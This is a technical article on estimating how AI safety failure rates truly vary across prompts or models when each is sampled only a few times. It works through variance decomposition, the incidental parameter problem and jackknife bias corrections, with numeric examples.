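# Estimating the true spread of AI failure rates from few samples per prompt or model

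## Why observed failure rates are more spread out than the true ones

The failure rate of an AI system is the probability that one of its responses breaks a stated rule, for instance by giving instructions for a crime. Language models generate text partly at random, so a model may refuse a prompt on one run and give a harmful answer on the next. Evaluators therefore estimate failure rates by sampling several responses to the same prompt, and a judge (a person or another model) labels each one as a failure or not. Because samples cost money, evaluators often test thousands of prompts with only a handful of samples each.

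A few samples per prompt estimate the overall average failure rate fairly well, but not the differences between prompts. Some prompts show more failures because they are more dangerous, others because of bad luck in a few draws, and the raw counts mix the two. This problem is much older than language models. Jochmans and Weidner (2018), in *Inference on a Distribution from Noisy Draws*, point to it in research on teachers, whose effects economists estimate from pupils' test scores, and on the skill of fund managers.

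Econometricians usually meet this problem in panel data, meaning repeated observations of many people, firms or prices. *Kernel Estimation for Panel Data with Heterogeneous Dynamics* (Okui and Yanagi, 2018) estimates each unit's mean and autocorrelation (the correlation between its outcomes a fixed number of steps apart), draws a smoothed histogram of the estimates, and corrects it with a jackknife, which compares the full record with its two halves. The theory assumes long records. Safety evaluations mostly have short records of yes-or-no outcomes, and it is far from obvious how much of the true distribution anyone can recover from those.

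### A table of yes-or-no outcomes

The data form a table with N rows and T columns. Each row is a unit whose failure rate we want to estimate, such as a prompt or a model. Each cell records one sample from that unit, with 1 for a failure and 0 for an acceptable response. A unit's true rate p is the probability, under fixed conditions, that a sample from it is a failure. Its raw rate r is the share of failures among its T samples.

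The units are usually prompts. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, ran 5,694 safety prompts on each of two models, first with 5 samples per prompt and then, in a separate run, with 150. They define a prompt's failure probability for a fixed model, generation settings and judging method, because changing any of these could change that probability.

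The units can also be models, in which case N may be a few dozen and p is the chance that a given model fails on a prompt picked at random from some pool. Or they can be deployments, such as the customer-service assistants that different companies run on the same underlying model, with T conversations sampled from each. Nothing in the table is specific to AI. Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, imagine a record of whether each of a million people had the flu in each of the past five years, and ask whether most people have similar risks or very different ones.

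If the T samples are independent and each has the same probability p of failure, the number of failures follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in T tosses of a biased coin.

Now take 1,000 prompts that all have a true rate of exactly 10%, and sample each of them five times. A prompt gets through all five samples without a failure with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. It fails exactly once with probability 5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴, or 33%. The remaining 8% of prompts fail at least twice. On average the evaluator sees this:

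| Failures in 5 samples | Raw rate | Expected number of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 590 |
| 1 | 20% | 328 |
| 2 | 40% | 73 |
| 3 | 60% | 8 |
| 4 or 5 | 80% or 100% | fewer than 1 |

Every prompt in the table has a true failure rate of 10%, so the true spread is zero. The raw rates still have a standard deviation of 0.134, which is larger than their mean. Chance alone makes the table look like a benchmark with 590 safe prompts, a middling group, and about 80 dangerous prompts that deserve a closer look. No prompt has a raw rate of 10%, because five samples allow only multiples of 20%.

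### How the variance splits

The size of this illusion follows from a short calculation. Write a unit's raw rate as its true rate plus a sampling error, r = p + e. A single yes-or-no outcome with probability p has variance p(1 − p), and averaging T independent outcomes divides that by T, so for a given p the error has variance p(1 − p)/T. The error also has mean zero at every value of p. It is therefore uncorrelated with p, and the two variances simply add:

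Var(r) = Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]/T

The variance and the mean E are both taken over units. In the example, the first term is zero and the second is 0.09/5 = 0.018, whose square root is the 0.134 above. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) apply this decomposition to language model benchmarks. They focus mainly on the precision of an average score or of a comparison between models, where differences between questions are a source of noise. The goal here is to measure those differences.

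The second term cannot be negative, so raw rates are, in expectation, at least as spread out as true ones. It shrinks only as T increases. Doubling the number of prompts makes the estimate of Var(r) more precise, but Var(r) still includes the second term, so it is not the variance of the true rates.

The identity can also be used in reverse, to estimate the true spread from the observed one. Tian and colleagues describe a large set of coins, each tossed twice, in which about a quarter land heads both times, a quarter land tails both times, and half land one of each. The observed rates of 0, ½ and 1 look very different, and their variance is 0.125. But if every coin had a true rate of ½, noise alone would produce a variance of 0.25/2, which is also 0.125. Noise therefore accounts for all of the observed variance, and nearly all the coins must be close to fair. Two tosses are too few to estimate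 any one coin's rate well, but two tosses of each of thousands of coins are enough to tell whether the rates differ.

One toss each would not have been enough to estimate the true spread. With T = 1, every raw rate is either 0 or 1, as *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) notes about single-sample testing. The right-hand side of the identity then reduces to m(1 − m), where m is the average failure rate, so it no longer depends on the true spread.

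The identity depends on the binomial assumption. If each model answers the same fixed list of prompts once, for example, the mix of easy and hard prompts doesn't vary by chance, so the noise is somewhat smaller than p(1 − p)/T. The identity also would not hold if the samples depended on one another.

### Reliability

Reliability is the share of the variance in observed rates that comes from variance in the true rates, Var(p)/Var(r). It is 1 when the observed rates differ only because the true rates do, and 0 in the example of the 1,000 identical prompts. The term comes from psychological testing. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter that applies it to AI evaluation, defines it as the share of score variance that reflects real differences between the models tested. The chapter also adds terms for prompts and raters.

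Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 prompts have a true failure rate of 2% and the other 500 have a rate of 18%. The average is still 10%, but one group now fails nine times as often as the other. With five samples each, 64% of prompts show no failure, compared with 59% when all the prompts were alike. The standard deviation of the raw rates is 0.152, compared with 0.134. A reader with only the raw rates would hardly notice the difference between the two cases. The true variance is 0.0064 and the noise term is 0.0167, so reliability is 28%. It rises to 79% with 50 samples per prompt and to 92% with 150.

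The number of samples needed depends on the true rates themselves. Miller considers a benchmark whose questions have true rates spread uniformly between 0 and 1. The true variance is then 1/12 and the noise term is 1/(6T), so reliability is T/(T + 2), or 71% at five samples. Safety evaluations tend to need more samples because, when failures are rare, most true rates are close to zero and the differences between them are small compared with the noise.

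Failure rates can be highly reliable and still wrong. A judge who mislabels the same kind of response every time shifts the rates without adding noise, so the error can't be detected from reliability.

### The incidental parameter problem

Neyman and Scott (1948) showed in *Consistent Estimates Based on Partially Consistent Observations* that errors can persist as data accumulate, contrary to statisticians' usual expectation, when every new unit adds a new unknown. They called a parameter structural if it affects an unlimited number of observations and incidental if it affects only a few.

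Their variance example has an instrument that measures N different quantities, T times each. The quantities are unrelated, and each has its own unknown value. These values are the incidental parameters. The measurement error is normal, with the same variance σ² throughout, and σ² is the structural parameter to be estimated. The standard method, maximum likelihood, chooses the parameter values under which the observed data are most probable. It estimates each quantity by the average of its T measurements, and σ² by the mean squared deviation from those averages. As N grows without limit, the second estimate settles at

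σ² × (T − 1)/T

With two measurements per quantity, the estimated variance is on average half the true variance, however many quantities the instrument measures. This is because the average of T measurements is always closer to those measurements than the true value is, so deviations from the average are too small.

The missing σ²/T appears as extra variance among the N averages, and this same excess inflates the spread of raw failure rates. In the example of 1,000 identical prompts, the variance within a prompt should be 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, but the average of r(1 − r) over the raw rates is 0.072. The missing 0.018 is the spurious variance between prompts.

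Neyman and Scott agreed that dividing by T − 1 instead of T corrects their example, but called this "undoubtedly true but beside the point", because maximum likelihood does not make the correction by itself. *Revisiting the Neyman-Scott model* (2013) argues that the model is ill-defined, because two observations can never determine a unit's mean, and that it therefore proves nothing against maximum likelihood. This dispute matters less for failure rates because Neyman and Scott wanted to estimate σ² and treated the unit means as nuisance parameters, while an evaluator who asks how failure rates vary wants the distribution of the incidental parameters, which are the rates themselves. The evaluator has to account for the noise in the estimated rates whichever side is right.

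If only the variance is needed, a similar correction is to subtract the average of r(1 − r)/(T − 1) from the variance of the raw rates. Wang tested a correction of this kind on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, treating 1,000 answers per problem as the truth and drawing five at a time. Without the correction, the estimated variance was off by about 70%, even when resampling enlarged the set to 2,000 questions. This is a severe case because Wang was estimating the variance of the difference between two models, which is small compared with the noise, but five samples per unit is common in safety testing too.

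### What an evaluator may want to know

The variance is seldom the final goal. An evaluator may want the whole rate distribution, to see for instance whether the prompts fall into distinct groups. A regulator may ask what share of units exceed some tolerable rate. A developer may want the share that never fail at all, or the chance that a unit fails at least once in k future uses, which for a true rate p and independent uses is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. In the example of 1,000 prompts with a true rate of 10%, raw rates taken at face value give a wrong answer to every one of these questions:

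| Quantity | Definition | True value | From raw rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | Var(p) | 0 | 0.018 |
| Rate distribution | density of p | a single spike at 10% | lumps at 0%, 20%, 40% and 60% |
| Share above a threshold of 15% | Pr(p > 0.15) | 0% | 41% |
| Share that never fail | Pr(p = 0) | 0% | 59% |
| Average chance of at least one failure in k = 20 uses | E[1 − (1 − p)ᵏ] | 88% | 41% |

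Raw rates make some prompts look dangerous when they are not, but they also understate the risk from repeated use by more than half, because they put the chance of failure at zero for 590 prompts.

Some of these quantities are likely to be harder to recover than others. The variance depends only on the averages of p and p², and the effect of noise on those averages can be calculated. In *Panel Data Analysis with Heterogeneous Dynamics*, Okui and Yanagi (2018) attribute part of the bias in such estimates to the Neyman–Scott problem and part to the curvature of the function being averaged. Both parts can be calculated for smooth functions. The share of units above a threshold is the average of a function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, so a tiny error can change how a nearby unit is classified. Noise also fattens the tails of the distribution, where evaluators tend to set their thresholds.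 Jochmans and Weidner cite research on fund managers in which ignoring the noise led to a large overestimate of the share with extreme skill. The full density is even harder to recover, since it determines the share above every possible threshold.

Estimating the share of units that never fail requires distinguishing a true rate of zero from one that is merely small. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, tested several models with three samples per prompt and found no failure in 81.7% of the prompt–model pairs. About as many pairs would have had no failures if every pair had a true rate of 6.5%. The pairs probably do not all have this rate, because several prompts failed in all three samples, which would be very unusual at 6.5%. But the data do not show how many of the pairs without failures have a true rate of exactly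 zero.

Estimating risk over k uses presents the same difficulty when k is much larger than T, because the risk then depends on failures too rare to have shown up in the test. A prompt with a true failure rate of one in a thousand has a 99.5% chance of passing a five-sample test, but a 63% chance of failing at least once over 1,000 uses.

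## Theory for long records: kernel density estimates and the half-panel jackknife

If every unit had a very long record, an evaluator could treat the raw rates as the true rates and plot their histogram. Economists often do something close to this with records of moderate length. Okui and Yanagi point to published studies that smoothed unit-level estimates into a density without any theory of when the result is accurate. They supply such a theory for the case where the number of units, N, and the length of each record, T, both grow without limit. The main question is how fast T must grow relative to N.

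### From records to a density

The method first takes each unit separately and computes the mean r of its outcomes y₁, …, y_T, numbered in the order of sampling. The autocovariance at distance d is the average of (y_t − r)(y_{t−d} − r) over the T − d pairs of outcomes that lie d steps apart. The autocovariance at d = 0 is the variance within the unit, and dividing the other autocovariances by it gives the autocorrelations. For yes-or-no outcomes, r is the raw rate and the variance is r(1 − r).

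The next step pools the units. The kernel density estimate at a point x is

f̂(x) = (1/Nh) × Σ K((x − rᵢ)/h)

where the sum runs over units, K is a symmetric curve with area 1 (a bell curve, for instance), and h is the bandwidth. The formula places one such curve on each unit's estimate and averages them. An analyst who wants the density of variances or autocorrelations puts those in place of rᵢ. No step requires a model of how the outcomes arise.

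If the true values were known, this would be an ordinary density estimate. Its bias would be about h²κf″(x)/2, where f is the true density and κ is the variance of K, because smoothing lowers peaks and fills in valleys. Its variance would be proportional to 1/(Nh), because a narrow bandwidth leaves few units near x. The best balance between bias and variance makes h proportional to N^(−1/5), which Okui and Yanagi take as the standard bandwidth. This bandwidth shrinks slowly as N grows, since N^(−1/5) falls from 0.25 for 1,000 units to 0.16 for 10,000.

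### How estimation noise biases the density

Since r = p + e, where e is the sampling error, the argument of the kernel is (x − p)/h − e/h. Halving the bandwidth h doubles the error term e/h, which is why a bandwidth narrow enough to show fine detail can make the estimate worse.

To see the size of the effect, expand the kernel around the true value, with u = (x − p)/h:

K((x − r)/h) = K(u) − (e/h)K′(u) + (e²/2h²)K″(u) − …

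Averaging K(u) over units and dividing by h gives the textbook estimate. The term in e/h averages to zero when r is a mean, because the error in r has mean zero whatever the value of p. The term in e² need not average to zero, since the mean of e² is the error variance, which is proportional to 1/T. Okui and Yanagi put its contribution to the density at order 1/(Th²), and that of the term in eʲ at order 1/(Th²)^(j/2). They call these contributions nonlinearity biases because they would disappear if K were linear. As h shrinks, the kernel bends more sharply, so even high-order terms can matter.

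The term in e/h does not average to zero for variances and autocorrelations. The estimated variance is too low by e², the shortfall that Neyman and Scott found, and this adds an incidental parameter bias of order 1/T to the density estimate.

| Bias | Order | Which densities |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | h² | all |
| Incidental parameter | 1/T | variances, autocovariances and autocorrelations, but not means |
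| Nonlinearity | 1/(Th²), plus higher terms | all |

For means, the order 1/(Th²) is only an upper bound. The coefficient in front of it contains the integral of K″, and this integral is zero for every kernel that meets Okui and Yanagi's assumptions, because the slope of such a kernel vanishes at both ends. Intuitively, noise moves some units away from x and brings others towards it, and where the density is smooth these flows nearly cancel. What remains is

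(1/2T) × the second derivative of s²(x)f(x)

where s²(x)/T is the error variance of a unit whose true value is x. The bandwidth has dropped out. A lemma of Jochmans and Weidner agrees with this: under their assumptions, the density of the noisy estimates differs from the true density by order 1/T everywhere. Peaks still come out too low and tails too high, but a narrow bandwidth does not make this part worse. The cancellation fails near an edge of the distribution, or at a spike where many units share the same true value, and there the bandwidth matters again.

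### How long the records must be

Okui and Yanagi prove that the density estimate converges to the truth if Th² grows without limit. The error in a unit's mean is of order 1/√T, so this condition requires the errors to become small compared with the bandwidth. With the standard bandwidth it becomes

N²/T⁵ → 0

Valid confidence intervals require more, because the higher nonlinearity terms must be small even compared with the standard error of the estimate, which itself shrinks as N grows. The condition is then

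N²/T³ → 0

These conditions depend on how many terms the expansion includes. If it stops at the J-th term, convergence requires N^(2+2/J)/T⁵ → 0, which is N³/T⁵ → 0 for J = 2. The milder condition above comes from using infinitely many terms, which works only if the outcomes have finite moments of every order, as yes-or-no outcomes always do.

For the density of means, Okui and Yanagi's conditions are sufficient for confidence intervals but probably stricter than necessary. A kernel estimate averages only the roughly Nh units near x, so its standard error is of order 1/√(Nh). If the noise bias is of order 1/T, as Jochmans and Weidner's lemma implies, then it is negligible beside the standard error exactly when Nh/T² → 0. With the standard bandwidth, this is the same as N²/T⁵ → 0. Okui and Yanagi argue that this weaker condition is not enough because the kernel becomes more curved as h shrinks,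 but for means that seems too pessimistic.

Fourth-order kernels, which are negative in places to reduce the smoothing bias, also relax the conditions. They allow a wider bandwidth, proportional to N^(−1/9), and convergence requires only that N²/T⁹ → 0.

If 5,694 prompts, the number in Broadwater and Broadwater's experiment, have failure rates with a standard deviation of 0.15, a common rule of thumb sets the bandwidth h at 1.06 × 0.15 × N^(−1/5), or about 0.028. The raw rate of a prompt with a true rate of 10% has a standard error of 0.134 with five samples and 0.024 with 150. With five samples, the noise is almost five times as wide as the bandwidth, so an expansion in powers of e/h is useless. Even with 150 samples, the noise is about as wide as the bandwidth.

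### The half-panel jackknife

A bias proportional to 1/T doubles when the record is cut in half. The half-panel jackknife uses this fact to estimate the bias and remove it. Okui and Yanagi take the method from Dhaene and Jochmans, and it applies to almost any quantity computed from a panel:

1. Compute the estimate from all T samples per unit.
2. Compute it again from the first T/2 samples of every unit, and again from the last T/2.
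3. Double the full-sample estimate and subtract the average of the two half-sample estimates.

If the full-sample estimate is the truth plus B/T, each half-sample estimate is the truth plus 2B/T on average. Twice the full-sample estimate minus the average of the two half-sample estimates therefore gives the truth on average, whatever the value of B.

Suppose the true values follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and the errors are normal with standard deviation ½. In the half records the error variance is twice as large. With very many units and a negligible bandwidth, the results are:

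| Quantity | True value | Full record | Half records | Jackknife |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density at the mean | 0.399 | 0.357 | 0.326 | 0.388 |
| Share above 1 standard deviation | 15.9% | 18.6% | 20.7% | 16.4% |
| Share above 2 standard deviations | 2.3% | 3.7% | 5.1% | 2.2% |

The uncorrected estimate overstates the share of extreme units by more than half, and the jackknife removes nearly all of this error. The example is favourable because the noise is moderate and every curve is smooth.

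For a kernel density, Okui and Yanagi stress that both halves must use the same bandwidth as the full sample. An automatic rule would tend to choose a wider one for the halves, because their estimates are more spread out. If it were 20% wider, a bias of order 1/(Th²) would be only 2/1.44 = 1.39 times as large in the halves as in the full sample, and the jackknife would leave 61% of it. The jackknife would also correct for differences in smoothing as if they were differences in noise. With a common bandwidth, the smoothing bias is the same in all three estimates, and the correction leaves it unchanged.

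The jackknife removes the incidental parameter bias and the leading nonlinearity bias, but Okui and Yanagi show that it does not relax the condition N²/T³ → 0. That condition comes from the higher-order terms of the expansion, which the jackknife does not cancel because they more than double when the record is halved. A bias proportional to T^(−3/2) grows by a factor of 2.83, so the jackknife multiplies it by −0.83. A bias proportional to 1/T² grows fourfold, so the jackknife doubles it and reverses its sign. In most panel problems, these terms are negligible and bias correction allows shorter records. They matter more in kernel density estimation because the kernel's curvature increases with the sample size.

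If T is odd, the halves are unequal. Okui and Yanagi split the record both ways, so five samples are divided three–two and then two–three, and average the four resulting estimates. This slightly overcorrects a 1/T bias, because the average of 1/3 and 1/2 is 0.417, whereas exact correction needs twice 1/5, or 0.4. Jochmans and Weidner weight each part's estimate by the part's length, which removes a 1/T bias exactly, however uneven the split.

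In theory, the correction does not reduce precision, because with long records all three estimates approach the one that the true values would give. With short records they differ, and the corrected estimate varies more from one dataset to the next than the uncorrected one. The corrected density can also be negative, since it subtracts one curve from another.

A third-order jackknife divides the record further to remove the next order of bias as well. In Okui and Yanagi's simulations, it did better than the half-panel version where the original bias was large, but often had more variance. They suggest computing both. If the two estimates agree, either is probably reliable, and if they differ, the higher-order bias is probably large.

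They did this for prices in American cities. Each unit was one of 48 goods or services in one of 51 cities, and the outcome was the gap between its log price there and in Albuquerque, recorded quarterly from 1990 to 2007. This gives N = 2,448 and T = 72. The correction changed the distribution of average price gaps only a little, lowering its standard deviation from 0.131 to 0.120. It changed the autocorrelations much more:

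| First-order autocorrelation of price gaps | Uncorrected | Half-panel jackknife | Third-order jackknife |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over units | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Standard deviation over units | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.13 |

The third-order correction removes about a third of the apparent spread in autocorrelations, even though each unit has 72 observations. The true spread is unknown, so we cannot tell from this comparison which of the three standard deviations is closest to it. But their 95% confidence intervals do not overlap, so the choice of correction matters more than the sampling of units.

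### Confidence intervals

Those intervals come from a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws N units at random from the data with replacement, redoes the whole calculation, and records how much the estimate changes. Each drawn unit keeps both its full-record and half-record estimates. Okui and Yanagi prove that the bootstrap reproduces the random variation of the estimate but not its bias. A bootstrap interval around an uncorrected estimate can therefore be narrow and in the wrong place, and they advise using such intervals only around a corrected estimate.

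For kernel densities, the bootstrap also does not account for the smoothing bias. Okui and Yanagi instead adapt a robust interval from Calonico, Cattaneo and Farrell. They estimate the smoothing bias from the second derivative of the estimated density and subtract it. They then compute the standard error from how much the units' contributions to the fully corrected estimate vary, so it includes the uncertainty that both corrections add. The usual alternative is to choose a bandwidth so narrow that the smoothing bias becomes negligible. Okui and Yanagi advise against this because, in their theory, a narrower bandwidth enlarges the nonlinearity biases.

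### Shares, quantiles and averages

An evaluator can estimate the share of units above a threshold x as 1 − F̂(x), where F̂(x), the empirical distribution function, is the share of units whose raw rates are at or below x. This does not require a density estimate, so there is no bandwidth to choose. Okui and Yanagi also analyse a smoothed version of F̂, but they recommend the unsmoothed one because it is easier to compute and works under weaker conditions on T.

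Jochmans and Weidner derived the leading bias of this count. If F is the true distribution function, then

E[F̂(x)] − F(x) = b(x)/T + smaller terms, where b(x) = ½ × the derivative of s²(x)f(x)

Noise moves some units from just above the threshold x to below it, and others from below to above. If the density is falling at x, as it usually is in the upper tail, more units start just below the threshold than just above it. If the noise is also about equal on both sides, more units cross upwards than downwards, so the count understates the share below x and overstates the share above. For the normal example, the formula predicts that the share above two standard deviations will be too high by 1.35 percentage points, compared with an exact figure of 1.4.

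The same calculation gives the bias of a quantile estimate. If q is the true value below which a given share of units lies, its estimate has bias −b(q)/(T·f(q)). In the normal example, this bias is positive above the mean and negative below it, so estimates of high quantiles are too high and estimates of low ones are too low.

Besides the split-panel jackknife, Jochmans and Weidner offer two corrections that need only each unit's estimate and its error variance, not the original records. The first estimates b(x) with a kernel and subtracts it. To correct a quantile, they use the same estimate to choose a less extreme quantile of the raw data. In the normal example, the 90th percentile is 1.28 for the true values and 1.43 for the raw values, but the 87th percentile of the raw values is about right. The second correction adds artificial noise to the data. Adding as much noise as the data already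 contain doubles the leading bias, so subtracting the noisier estimate from twice the original removes that bias, much as the half-panel jackknife does.

A common alternative is to shrink each unit's estimate towards the overall mean. Jochmans and Weidner point out that this improves the estimates of individual units but not the estimate of their distribution. In the normal example the true variance is 1. The variance of the raw estimates is too high, at 1.25, and that of the best shrunken estimates is too low, at 0.8.

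Averages of smooth functions are easier than shares. To estimate the mean of g(p) over units, one can average g(r), and the leading bias is then

½ × E[g″(p)s²(p)]/T

For g(p) = p², this is the noise term in the variance identity. For the chance of at least one failure in k uses, g(p) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, the second derivative is negative, so raw rates understated the risk in the example of 1,000 identical prompts. For k = 20 in that example, the leading term gives a bias of −51 percentage points, close to the actual −47, although the theory is guaranteed to be accurate only for much smaller biases.

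Okui and Yanagi show that confidence intervals based on uncorrected averages of this kind are valid if N/T² → 0, and that with the half-panel jackknife they are valid if N/T² converges to any finite value. The true values need not follow a continuous distribution, so the units may fall into a few distinct groups, as long as they are not all identical. For the empirical distribution function, their condition is stricter, close to N³/T⁴ → 0, because they do not assume a particular form for the noise and can only bound the bias. Jochmans and Weidner assume more about the noise and show that the bias is exactly of order 1/T, so they need only N/T² → 0 without a correction and N/T⁴ → 0 with one.

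The table gives these ratios for three datasets. A ratio far above 1 is a warning, but only the orders of magnitude are informative, because the conditions describe what happens as N and T grow and leave out constants.

| Estimate | Ratio that must vanish | 5,694 prompts, T = 5 | 5,694 prompts, T = 150 | 2,448 price series, T = 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density, convergence | N²/T⁵ | 10,000 | 0.0004 | 0.003 |
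| Kernel density, confidence intervals | N²/T³ | 260,000 | 10 | 16 |
| Distribution function, weak noise assumptions | N³/T⁴ | 300 million | 365 | 546 |
| Distribution function (stronger noise assumptions) or smooth average, uncorrected | N/T² | 228 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Distribution function, stronger noise assumptions, corrected | N/T⁴ | 9 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |

With five samples per prompt, every ratio is too large, and adding prompts makes them all worse because the confidence intervals narrow around a wrong value. With 150 samples, the averages and the corrected distribution function look safe. Confidence intervals for the density do not, though they also look unsafe for the price data that Okui and Yanagi chose as their application.

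Okui and Yanagi's test of whether two separate groups of units have the same distribution does not need these conditions. It uses the largest gap between the groups' empirical distribution functions. If both groups have the same T and truly behave alike, both functions have the same bias, which cancels, so the test is valid for records of any length. An evaluator could use it to compare two sets of prompts, but not the same prompts on two models, because the groups must be independent. With short records, the test may easily miss a real difference.

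### What the theory assumes

T must grow with N, since none of the corrections removes all the bias when T is fixed. The units must be independent draws from one population, and each unit's behaviour must stay the same throughout its record. Outcomes of the same unit may depend on one another, but Okui and Yanagi require this dependence to fade as the outcomes get further apart in the record. For autocorrelations, they also require every unit's variance to exceed a positive minimum, because the autocorrelation has the variance as its denominator.

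The true values must follow a continuous distribution with a smooth density that is positive around x, and x must lie inside the distribution's range, not at its edge. This rules out identical units, a small number of distinct groups, and a point mass at zero. Okui and Yanagi also assume that the moments of the errors change smoothly with the true value and that the kernel is infinitely differentiable. The Epanechnikov kernel, which they use in their simulations and price application, has corners, so it fails the last condition. They report similar price results with other kernels, so this probably matters little in practice.

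Jochmans and Weidner allow the error variance to depend on the true value, as p(1 − p) does. But they require the variance to stay above a positive minimum, and p(1 − p) falls to zero as p does. They also assume that the errors have a continuous distribution without skew. Skewed errors leave the leading bias unchanged but make the remaining bias larger, of order T^(−3/2) instead of 1/T², so the corrected estimates need N/T³ → 0. The continuity assumption is harder to drop, and yes-or-no samples violate it, since five of them can produce only six different raw rates.

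## What the jackknife does to small failure counts

These corrections can work even with very few observations per unit. Jochmans and Weidner simulated 200 units with five observations each and normally distributed errors. A test at the 5% level wrongly rejected the true share of units below the 10th percentile 93% of the time with the uncorrected estimate, and 5% of the time with a corrected one. Failure counts are harder to correct because they are discrete and most prompts in a safety test have a count of zero.

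For such counts, the binomial distribution gives the exact average result of the half-panel jackknife. Unless a source is named, the figures below come from that calculation. The calculation assumes independent samples and a very large number of units, so only the noise within units matters.

### Averages of powers

The jackknife works perfectly for the variance. Let r₁ and r₂ be a unit's raw rates in the two halves of its record. If T is even, the full-record rate r is their average, and the jackknife turns r² into

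2r² − ½(r₁² + r₂²) = r₁r₂

The squares cancel, leaving only the product r₁r₂. Noise inflates r² on average because a squared error is never negative. The errors in r₁ and r₂ are independent, so the product of the errors averages zero, and r₁r₂ averages exactly p².

The same algebra applies to the square of the overall mean, so the corrected variance is the covariance between the first-half and second-half rates across units. Its expected value is the true variance times (N − 1)/N, so with 5,694 prompts the estimate is too low by less than 0.02% on average. This holds for any even T, including T = 2, and for any distribution of rates, including one where all units have the same rate and one with a point mass at zero.

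The correction that subtracts the average of r(1 − r)/(T − 1) is as free of noise bias as the jackknife and somewhat more precise, because it uses the product of every pair of samples from a unit. The jackknife uses only pairs with one sample in each half, which are four of the six pairs when there are four samples and 25 of the 45 when there are ten.

If T is odd, averaging over the two uneven splits overcorrects slightly. In the earlier example of 1,000 prompts, each with a true failure rate of 10% and five samples, the true variance is 0, the raw variance is 0.018, and the corrected variance is −0.0015 on average.

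The third moment, the average of p³, helps to show whether a few units are much riskier than the rest. For raw rates,

E[r³] = E[p³] + 3E[p²(1 − p)]/T + c/T², where c = E[p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)]

The jackknife removes the term in 1/T but not the last term, c/T². That term is four times as large in the half records, so the jackknife turns it into 2c/T² − 4c/T², leaving an error of −2c/T². When failures are rare, c is close to the average failure rate, which may be far larger than the average of p³. If every prompt has a true failure rate of 10% and T = 4, the true third moment is 0.001, the raw estimate is 0.012, and the corrected estimate is −0.008, even though an average of cubed probabilities can't be negative. With T = 150, the remaining error is less than 1% of the true value.

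These results fit Okui and Yanagi's theory for averages of smooth functions, such as powers. They note that their conditions exclude the function that equals 1 up to a threshold and 0 beyond it. An evaluator who jackknifes the share of units above a threshold therefore has to rely on Jochmans and Weidner's theorem, which assumes continuous errors.

### Discrete raw rates

With few samples, the full and half records have different possible raw rates. Four samples can give a rate of 25%, but two can give only 0%, 50% or 100%. The table shows how the jackknife changes the whole distribution when every prompt has a true rate of 10% and T = 4.

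| Raw rate | Share of prompts, full record | Share of prompts, half records | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65.6% | 81% | 50.2% |
| 25% | 29.2% | impossible | 58.3% |
| 50% | 4.9% | 18% | −8.3% |
| 75% | 0.4% | impossible | 0.7% |
| 100% | 0.01% | 1% | −1.0% |

The corrected shares add up to 100%, apart from rounding, and have the correct mean (10%) and variance (exactly zero). But they badly misrepresent the shape of the rate distribution. A kernel density estimate with a narrow bandwidth would show peaks at 0% and 25% and a negative dip at 50%, whereas the true distribution is a single spike at 10%. A wide bandwidth would hide the dip by blurring it together with the peaks.

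The same problem makes threshold counts erratic. Suppose each prompt is sampled ten times, and 90% of prompts have a true failure rate of 1% while the other 10% have a rate of 40%. For any threshold between 1% and 40%, the true share of prompts above it is 10%.

| A prompt counts if its raw rate is | Failures needed in 10 samples | Failures needed in 5 samples | Raw share | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
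| above 5% | 1 | 1 | 18.5% | 23.5% |
| at least 20% | 2 | 1 | 9.9% | 6.2% |
| above 20% | 3 | 2 | 8.3% | 10.0% |
| above 35% | 4 | 2 | 6.2% | 5.6% |

The corrected share is 6.2% if the evaluator counts rates of "at least 20%" and 10.0% if the evaluator counts rates "above 20%", although no prompt has a true rate of exactly 20% and the choice should make no difference. The second figure is nearly perfect, but only by luck. Under the first rule, a single failure in a half record is enough, and 4.9% of the low-risk prompts have at least one by chance. The half records therefore put 13.6% of prompts over the threshold, compared with 9.9% in the full record. The jackknife subtracts this difference as noise bias, although much of it comes from the looser requirement in the half records.

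With a threshold of 5%, the jackknife moves the estimate in the wrong direction. One failure puts a prompt over the threshold in both the full record of ten samples and the half record of five, and a low-risk prompt has more chances to fail in ten samples than in five. The share of prompts over the threshold therefore rises from 13.6% with five samples to 18.5% with ten, and the jackknife extrapolates this rise to 23.5%. With much longer records, the share would fall back towards 10%, because a single failure would no longer put a prompt above 5%.

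Okui and Yanagi assume that the estimated means have a smooth distribution. They think it may be possible to relax this assumption, but only with a different proof. For failure counts, the assumption becomes more reasonable as T grows and the possible raw rates move closer together. With 150 samples, the possible rates are two-thirds of a percentage point apart, which is close enough for a threshold of 20% but not for 0.5%.

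### Units that never fail

To estimate the share of units that never fail, an evaluator might apply the jackknife to the share with no observed failures. A unit with no failures then counts as 1, and a unit with failures in both halves of its record counts as 0. A unit whose failures are all in one half counts as −½, because the other half has none.

For units with a true rate p, the corrected share is, on average,

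2(1 − p)ᵀ − (1 − p)^(T/2)

If every prompt fails 10% of the time and T = 4, the raw share of prompts that never fail is 0.656 and the corrected share is 0.502, while the true share is 0. At a true failure rate of 50%, the corrected share is −0.125, the lowest value the formula can give for any p and T.

Somewhat longer records may not help. For a true rate of 10%, the results are:

| Samples per prompt | Raw share with no failures | Corrected share | True share that never fail |
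|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65.6% | 50.2% | 0% |
| 10 | 34.9% | 10.7% | 0% |
| 20 | 12.2% | −10.6% | 0% |
| 40 | 1.5% | −9.2% | 0% |

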